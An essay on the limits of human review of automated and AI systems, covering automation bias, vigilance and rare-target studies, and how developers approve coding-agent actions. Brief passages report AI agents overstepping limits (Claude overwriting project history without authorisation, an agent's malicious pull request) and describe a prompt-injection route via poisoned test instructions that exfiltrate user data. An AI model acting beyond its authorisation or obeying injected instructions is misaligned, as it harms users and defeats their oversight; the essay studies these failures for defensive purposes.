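Participants had good reason to follow the AI at the start. A physician who classifies 75% of recordings correctly without help, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on 27% of recordings. The AI would be right in eight out of nine of those disagreements. In the last block, however, the same physician would disagree with the AI on seven or eight recordings out of ten. If the AI were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten would happen only about 0.6% of the time.

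A physician who disagrees with the AI that often could conclude that either the AI or their own hearing is failing. Schlicker and colleagues found some signs of self-doubt. On five-point scales, trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 and confidence in the final answer from 3.39 to 3.04. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers dropped earlier in the session than trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves instead of the system.

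In the flight simulator, people could neglect the automated task because they were busy with others, but here everyone had to classify every recording. The results are therefore better evidence of automation bias than of complacency, although both ideas predict lapses like the participants' failure to notice the decline.

Most of the 48 participants were inexperienced: 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were resident physicians, most likely within six years of graduating. Controlling for work experience did not change the results, but only 11 participants were more senior. All participants saw the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was also wrong every time, so it is unclear whether the pictures or the AI's errors mattered more in the last block.

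Errors could be easier to catch in a clinic than in this laboratory, because physicians can examine the patient and look at other test results. But physicians may also be tired or rushed, and a real malfunction may be much subtler than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row.

People notice that an AI makes errors more readily than they notice that it is getting worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment published in April 2026, 93% of participants who had been warned about AI errors said afterwards that they had detected some, as did 82% of those who had not been warned. However, they were answering a direct question about errors in general. Someone who has noticed a few mistakes may still think they are normal for a good system.

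### Wrong advice on a single case

People can show automation bias without having used a system for long. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. Teachers could easily work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that the proposal came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader.

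When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average about 1.6 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labelled as coming from an AI, compared with 1.4 if it was labelled as coming from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

Most of the error remained when teachers thought a colleague, rather than an AI, had proposed the grade. On average, they were still almost 1.5 points away from the fair grade, and leaving the harsh grade unchanged would have put them 3 points away. People hesitate to overturn a grade that somebody has already given, and the AI label made them somewhat more hesitant in one direction.

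Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as more able, and to a lesser extent as more responsible for its decisions. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers measured these perceptions after the teachers had chosen their grades. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the grading was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with deference to a more able grader. The effect was statistically clear among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those comfortable with technology, but not among their counterparts. The differences between these groups are uncertain, so there is only weak evidence that technical confidence makes people worse reviewers.

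Radiologists have shown much larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. These comparisons exaggerate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because a correct suggestion may raise accuracy above what the reader would achieve alone.

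*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment alongside larger trials and treats the evidence of harm as preliminary. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. Readers who sometimes follow bad advice can still do better overall if the advice is usually good. Sánchez also describes a trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

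Some radiologists make the opposite mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. This is an error when both come from the same image, because an unclear scan can easily make both wrong. Telling reviewers to trust AI less could therefore make this group perform worse.

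### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

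The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Fortune (2019), it changed its classification of her several times and never predicted that she would cross the vehicle's path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Streetsblog (2019) reports that the system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid a collision, but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator braked after the car had hit the woman.

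Nobody could have responded usefully to that alarm, so safety depended on the operator watching the road unprompted. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking away for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where a phone lay, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. In an interview recorded in the NTSB preliminary report, the operator said that the glances were at the self-driving system's display and that neither of the two phones in the car was in use before the crash. The board rejected this account in its final report and named distraction by the phone throughout the trip as the main reason for the failure to monitor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

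The NTSB reported that the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. The similarity to the flight simulator, where monitoring suffered after 20 minutes, is probably a coincidence, because the operator was distracted throughout the trip.

Moray's objection has some force here, since Uber had designed a job that consisted mainly of waiting for a rare failure. But a missed failure could kill someone, so an operator who allocated attention sensibly would not have left the road unwatched for long. The NTSB report assigned responsibility to Uber as well as the operator, and listed the company's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

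Uber's managers could have checked whether operators were following the rules by watching recordings from cameras inside the vehicles, but the board found that they rarely did. Before the crash, the company had also stopped sending a second operator in each car.

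## Rare failures: why the cases that matter most are the ones missed

The operator in Tempe was not watching the road, but people also miss rare problems when they are looking for them. Psychologists have studied this in two ways. Some follow a person through a long watch to measure the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. Others compare searches in which targets are common with searches in which they are rare, and find that people miss a larger share of the rare targets. This low-prevalence effect does not depend on how long a person has been working. A reviewer who takes regular breaks may avoid the vigilance decrement and still miss a bad case at the start of the day, because nearly every case for weeks has been sound.

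### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the air force in 1943. He built an imitation radar screen on which a clock-like hand moved round in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Observers had to report the double jumps for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews. A telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging observers to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

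Detection can fall because sensitivity falls or because the criterion rises. Researchers have argued about which is responsible since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion rises, while Mackworth and Taylor concluded that sensitivity falls. In 1979, Parasuraman found that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard in memory, as when they listened for a tone slightly louder than usual. In 1995, See and colleagues reviewed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had declined in most of them, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

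*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) attributes part of the trouble to how few false alarms observers raise in these experiments. A higher criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but false alarms cannot fall below zero. Suppose an observer detects 80% of signals in the first half of a test and raises a false alarm on one non-signal in 1,000. In the second half, the observer's criterion is higher, and the rates fall to 65% and one in 5,000. If each half contains 200 non-signals, the researcher will probably count no false alarms in either. The researcher then sees fewer hits but no change in false alarms, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

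Thomson and colleagues tested this by showing people a series of words and asking them to respond to four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted responses to all the words, but when they compared only targets and lures, it held steady and the criterion rose. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning about false alarms but think it goes too far to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every case.

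Observers may also stop attending for a while. Suppose the reviewer in the first section, who catches 80% of bad cases and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones, starts approving every second case unread. Both rates halve. The calculated sensitivity falls from 2.5 to 1.7 and the criterion rises from 0.4 to 1.1, although the reviewer judges the cases they read exactly as before. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that measured such lapses separately and found lapses, a higher criterion and lower sensitivity. Two later studies that used the same method found reliable evidence only of lapses and a higher criterion.

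The criterion may rise because observers learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies in which people at first reported more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true number. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect taking hold during the session.

### A million mammograms

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of people who do this kind of work for a living. It analysed screening results for 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts examined each woman's images independently and at their own pace. Over as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they caught did not measurably change. They got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and had fewer false alarms, which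 reduced the share of women called back for further tests from 4.7% to 3.2%.

The experts' criterion seems to have risen, as in the laboratory, but without a visible increase in missed cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts start out calling back so many women that a higher criterion excludes mainly those with minimal signs of disease. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which they discuss, the number of cancers found did fall slightly, by 5% over the first 100 cases in a batch, while false alarms fell by 19%.

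A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides, whereas Mackworth's signal disappeared in a moment. Working through a queue of AI decisions is more like reading mammograms, while watching a live display of an agent's actions is more like operating radar. The English experts also chose when to rest, so we can't infer from their results what happens when tired people have to stay at the screen to meet a quota.

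### Missing what seldom appears

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the lower prevalence as 2% and notes that false alarms fell as misses rose.

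Radiologists show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during ordinary work, more than double the share missed in the second reading. Wolfe infers that low prevalence may cause half of the errors in screening. That estimate attributes the whole gap to prevalence, but the radiologists in the second reading also knew they were in a study, and people do not always read images in a study as they would in the clinic.

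A particular kind of problem can be rare even where problems in general are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little practice at recognising these rare items, which may explain some of the difference. Unfamiliarity would also affect reviewers of AI output, who have seen the rarest failures least.

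### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect by two changes in behaviour. People who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner, and they need more evidence before deciding that something is a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study that suggests stopping early matters more. With targets in 10% of images, people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses, and had looked at it but not reported it in the other 24%.

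People who search for longer find more rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a target in 10% of images. Students who took longer to decide that an image had no target were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. But Kunar and colleagues found that people made to respond more slowly still tended to miss rare targets, perhaps because a person can wait without searching.

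Becker and colleagues also found a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often, in tasks where giving up early could not explain it. In one experiment, shapes drifted continuously across the screen, so people never had to finish with an image or press a "nothing here" button. The effect was about as large as in still images. In another, people looked for Ts and Ls, and one letter was four times as common as the other. They missed the rarer letter more often, even though they were looking for both in the same search.

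A simpler explanation is that people get used to pressing the "no target" button and press it before they can stop themselves. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Later researchers, including Peltier and Becker, also let people do this but still found the effect. An undo button for approvals may catch some of these slips, but most misses probably have another cause.

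### What 29 publications show together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), the most complete summary of this research, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a search in which 1% to 30% of images had a target and one in which about half did.

When targets were rare, people said "yes" much less readily. Their criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations on average (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence value from the high-prevalence value. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, did not reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

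Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. This offers no support for the idea that experts are immune, though it does not show that the two groups are equally susceptible.

The shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.034, in a set of 24 tests of possible influences), but experiments that varied feedback directly are consistent with it. In one, where people looked for road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even widened their idea of a category as its members became rarer, and so reported more of them.

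Reviewers of AI output seldom learn whether their approvals were right, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. But radiologists also get only partial feedback, and they still missed more than twice as many cancers in ordinary work.

The true shift may also be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are the likelier cause. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Even so, publication bias would have to be extreme to produce an effect this large if there were no real one.

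### How much evidence should a reviewer demand?

The first section gave the best criterion for a prevalence of 2%. To derive the general rule, suppose that a share p of cases is bad, that a miss does harm M and that a false alarm does harm A. The reviewer looks at a case and forms an impression e of it. Objecting is the better choice if the expected harm of approving is greater:

P(bad | e) × M > P(sound | e) × A

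By Bayes' theorem, P(bad | e) and P(sound | e) stand in the ratio of p × P(e | bad) to (1 − p) × P(e | sound). Putting these in and rearranging gives:

P(e | bad) ÷ P(e | sound) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (A ÷ M)

The left side is the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more likely a bad case is to produce this impression than a sound one. The right side is the minimum ratio at which a reviewer should object. The table assumes that misses and false alarms are equally harmful and that the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.5, as the two genuine readers in the first section did.

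| Prevalence | Evidence ratio to demand | Bad cases missed | False alarms among sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 9 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 93% | 0.003% |

When 1% of cases are bad, this reviewer makes the fewest errors by letting almost three-quarters of the bad ones through. The reviewer should return to the threshold for objecting used when 50% are bad only if a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is far worse than that, as with the deletion of a customer database, the reviewer should object on quite weak evidence even though such actions are rare.

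The same reasoning applies to how long a reviewer should search. Suppose one more minute of reading would reveal the problem in a tenth of bad cases. That minute finds a problem one time in 20 if half the cases are bad, but only one time in 1,000 if 1% are. At the lower rate, the extra minute is worthwhile only if missing a problem is worse than losing 1,000 minutes of the reviewer's time.

We can also use the formula to measure the gap between a reviewer's incentives and everyone else's. Suppose a company loses 1,000 hours to a miss and one hour to a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the company should want an objection at any evidence ratio above about 0.1, so the reviewer should object unless the evidence favours a sound case by more than ten to one. But the reviewer's manager penalises delay, so the reviewer also loses an hour to each false alarm. Only one miss in 50 is traced back to the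 reviewer, who then loses 20 hours, an average of 0.4 hours per miss. The reviewer's threshold is therefore 99 × 1 ÷ 0.4, or about 250, so a sensible reviewer would object only at an evidence ratio about 2,500 times as high as the company's threshold. The penalty for delay also discourages extra reading, so the reviewer spends less time looking for problems.

Experiments show that people respond to such incentives, but only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some untrained people searching mammograms that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, with no detectable change in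 their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers, so a signature alone may do little for reviewers who already know that the work matters.

### When the AI system gets better

As an AI system improves, its failures become rarer, and people catch a smaller share of rare failures. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, reviewers checking 10,000 cases of which 5,000 are bad would miss 7% of the bad ones, or 350. If the system improved until only 100 were bad, they would miss 30%, or 30. The better system is still much safer, but its failures have become 50 times rarer while missed failures have become only about 12 times rarer. A company that tested its reviewers on the old system and assumed the same 7% would expect seven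 missed failures instead of 30.

The danger is greatest if the company uses that estimate to justify giving the system more important work. The remaining failures may also be subtler than those the developers fixed, and reviewers who trust the system may check it less. Test cases can make problems seem more common, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, describes the effect as stubborn.

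All of this assumes that reviewing text, code or decisions resembles searching an image. The formula for the criterion applies to anyone who must judge uncertain evidence, so a loan officer or code reviewer has the same reason to demand more evidence before flagging a case when bad cases are rare. Experiments on tasks other than search also provide some support. Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces and missed more mismatches when these were rare, but only when they received feedback. In Thomson's experiment, the criterion rose over time when people judged the meaning of words.

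The analogy is weaker for the search itself. A radiologist who looks at the right spot may see the tumour at once, but a programmer can miss the fault in a line until they work out what the line does. For a programmer, stopping early would then mean thinking less about each line, which could reduce sensitivity as well as raise the criterion. Programmers can also run tests, which do not become less thorough when faults are rare. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* likens security analysts, who sift through mostly false alerts, to people on watch, but this comparison does not establish how many intrusions the analysts miss.

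The finding about ultra-rare items may be the most relevant to code review. Reviewers find small faults all the time, but deliberate back doors are rare. If programmers behave like the players of the game, regularly finding ordinary bugs will not keep them ready to spot a back door.

Researchers could test this by copying the hospital experiment. They would give programmers the same 50 flawed changes twice, once among 50 sound changes and once among 5,000, with enough time between to forget them. If the rates of hits and false alarms both fell in the larger set, that would point to a higher criterion. If only the hit rate fell, the programmers would have become worse at telling flawed code from sound code, and persuading them to object more readily would not fully solve the problem.

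## Approving the actions and code of AI agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to review both the code it writes and the actions it takes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that if an agent reads a file of passwords or deletes a folder outside the project, the finished code may show no sign of it. They cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 31% of developers said they used AI agents in 2025 and 59% of a smaller group said so in April 2026.

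### What an approval prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. Claude Code reads some files, changes one and runs the test again. Under manual approval, the default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026, it asks for permission and waits before changing a file or running a command. The programmer can refuse, allow the action once, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

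The user usually sees one line of raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs. Some products only ask whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever the file setup.py contains. To judge the command, the user would have to open the file. Otherwise they lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, however carefully they read the prompt.

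The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had told the user too little (some cases involved both). Uninformative prompts can lead users to stop reviewing each action. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist who often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking to do, or why, describes getting annoyed by the constant requests and then giving it blanket permission for many common commands.

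Many developers admit that they don't read permission prompts closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

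These are people's own accounts, and programmers can misjudge their own work. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up, but they took 19% longer with the tools.

Developers say they vary their attention with the risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This is sensible, but it works only if the user can recognise a risky request from the text on the screen.

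Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, but developers who know about incidents may also be more candid about their habits.

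### From 93% to 97% approval

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve.

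Claude Code can set out everything it intends to do before it starts, so that the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan at once. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests. The two figures measure different things, since users may reject a harmless plan simply because they want the work done another way. Still, they show that users of the same product can give considered answers to questions they understand and care about.

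Many users had turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same thing in practice. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appeared.

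### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

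Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier built on a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
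|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%. If testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

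Far fewer commands would be stopped if the person could overrule the classifier. Testers who approved as readily as they did in the experiment would have let through 800 of the commands it blocked, and the tester and classifier together would have stopped only 137. A person who knows that the classifier has blocked a command would probably look more carefully, but the experiment did not test this. This matters in practice because Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

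Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Either alert fatigue or the low-prevalence effect could cause this drop. But each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early approved it too.

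We cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity because Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands. As a rough guide, suppose they refused 3% of them, the share of prompts that ordinary users refuse. Their criterion would then be about 1.5 and their d′ about 0.8, compared with 2.5 for the genuine readers in the first section. With a d′ of 0.8, testers could catch 80% of dangerous commands only by refusing about half of the safe ones, so telling them to be stricter would not have helped much.

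In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its high score does not come from blocking nearly everything.

### How far the experiment applies to real work

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether programmers behave the same way in their own work. Testers had nothing to lose if a command wrecked the project, which was not theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make them more careful.

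The paid testers were working on somebody else's project, so they also lacked the knowledge that makes a programmer's judgement most valuable, which is what the request was meant to allow. In the test described in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user had not authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who made that request knows what they meant by it, so the six extra catches in the experiment may understate what an attentive owner could add.

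Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default, and it benefits commercially when agents work longer without interruption. It supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The data also don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions, because they cover only flagged ones.

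Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. It wrote in an earlier post that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off with the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer reports that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the classifier for most work but verifies each action by hand when an agent is working on production systems. People could be much better at reviewing a few important actions in a system they know well than at reviewing a stream of routine ones, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much better.

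Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. However, Willison (2026) notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier running. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that might still work. The instructions for running a project's tests could tell the agent to download files first, using a package that secretly sends the user's data to the attacker.

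A person shown that download command in an approval prompt would have little chance of spotting the trick either. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage even if no one noticed the attack.

### Prompts in plain language

People did much better in an experiment with clearer prompts. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount.

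The 34 participants who decided on every action refused the seven unrequested ones 59.6% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, more than twice the rough figure for Anthropic's testers. Some of the seven were hardly objectionable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and excluding that action raises the refusal rate to 68%.

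Plain language may not be the main reason for the difference. Seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so participants had much more reason to expect a problem than someone who sees one bad command in a long session. The study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. A fairer test of wording would show some people a rare dangerous command as raw text and show others a description of the same command's effects.

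Yan also found that people who saw fewer prompts were not stricter about them. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose to allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Participants felt about equally in control in both groups, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how many unrequested actions a person stops.

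### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

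Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users have replaced a gate with a switch. This is reasonable if the user is watching and can correct mistakes afterwards. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible on its public API, which other companies use to build on its models.

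The interruptions show that experienced users follow at least some of the work, but they are weaker evidence that these users would catch a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can have several minutes to notice a misunderstanding, whereas a deletion may finish before anyone has read the command.

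Users may interrupt more often without paying closer attention. With automatic approval on, they have to interrupt to stop an action that they could previously have refused at the prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That alone does not show neglect, since most turns may go well.

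Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found no sign that those who give agents more freedom make up for it with other precautions. In 48 of 77 comparisons, each pairing a kind of work with a type of action, these developers more often approved the remaining prompts without close review. They were also no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could reach. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users are shifting their attention to where it matters most, although the survey relied on volunteers' own accounts of their work.

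### Reviewing the code afterwards

A programmer or agent usually submits finished code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can comment on before it joins the shared code. Review at this stage can stop a serious attack. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a human maintainer stopped a malicious contribution from an AI agent during its July 2026 incident.

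*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents on GitHub. Someone may still have read the code before accepting it, since GitHub does not record reading. Projects also differ greatly in how much they review, so comparing agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects is more informative.

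In those projects, 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's. Other AI tools did much of this reviewing. Humans did the review without AI in 8% of the reviewed pull requests from agents and 25% of those from people. But the shares in which a human took any part in the review were almost equal, at 30% for agents and 31% for people.

About 26% of humans' comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on people's work. Most of the rest fell into a category that included detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues therefore warn against using the number of reviews to measure human oversight.

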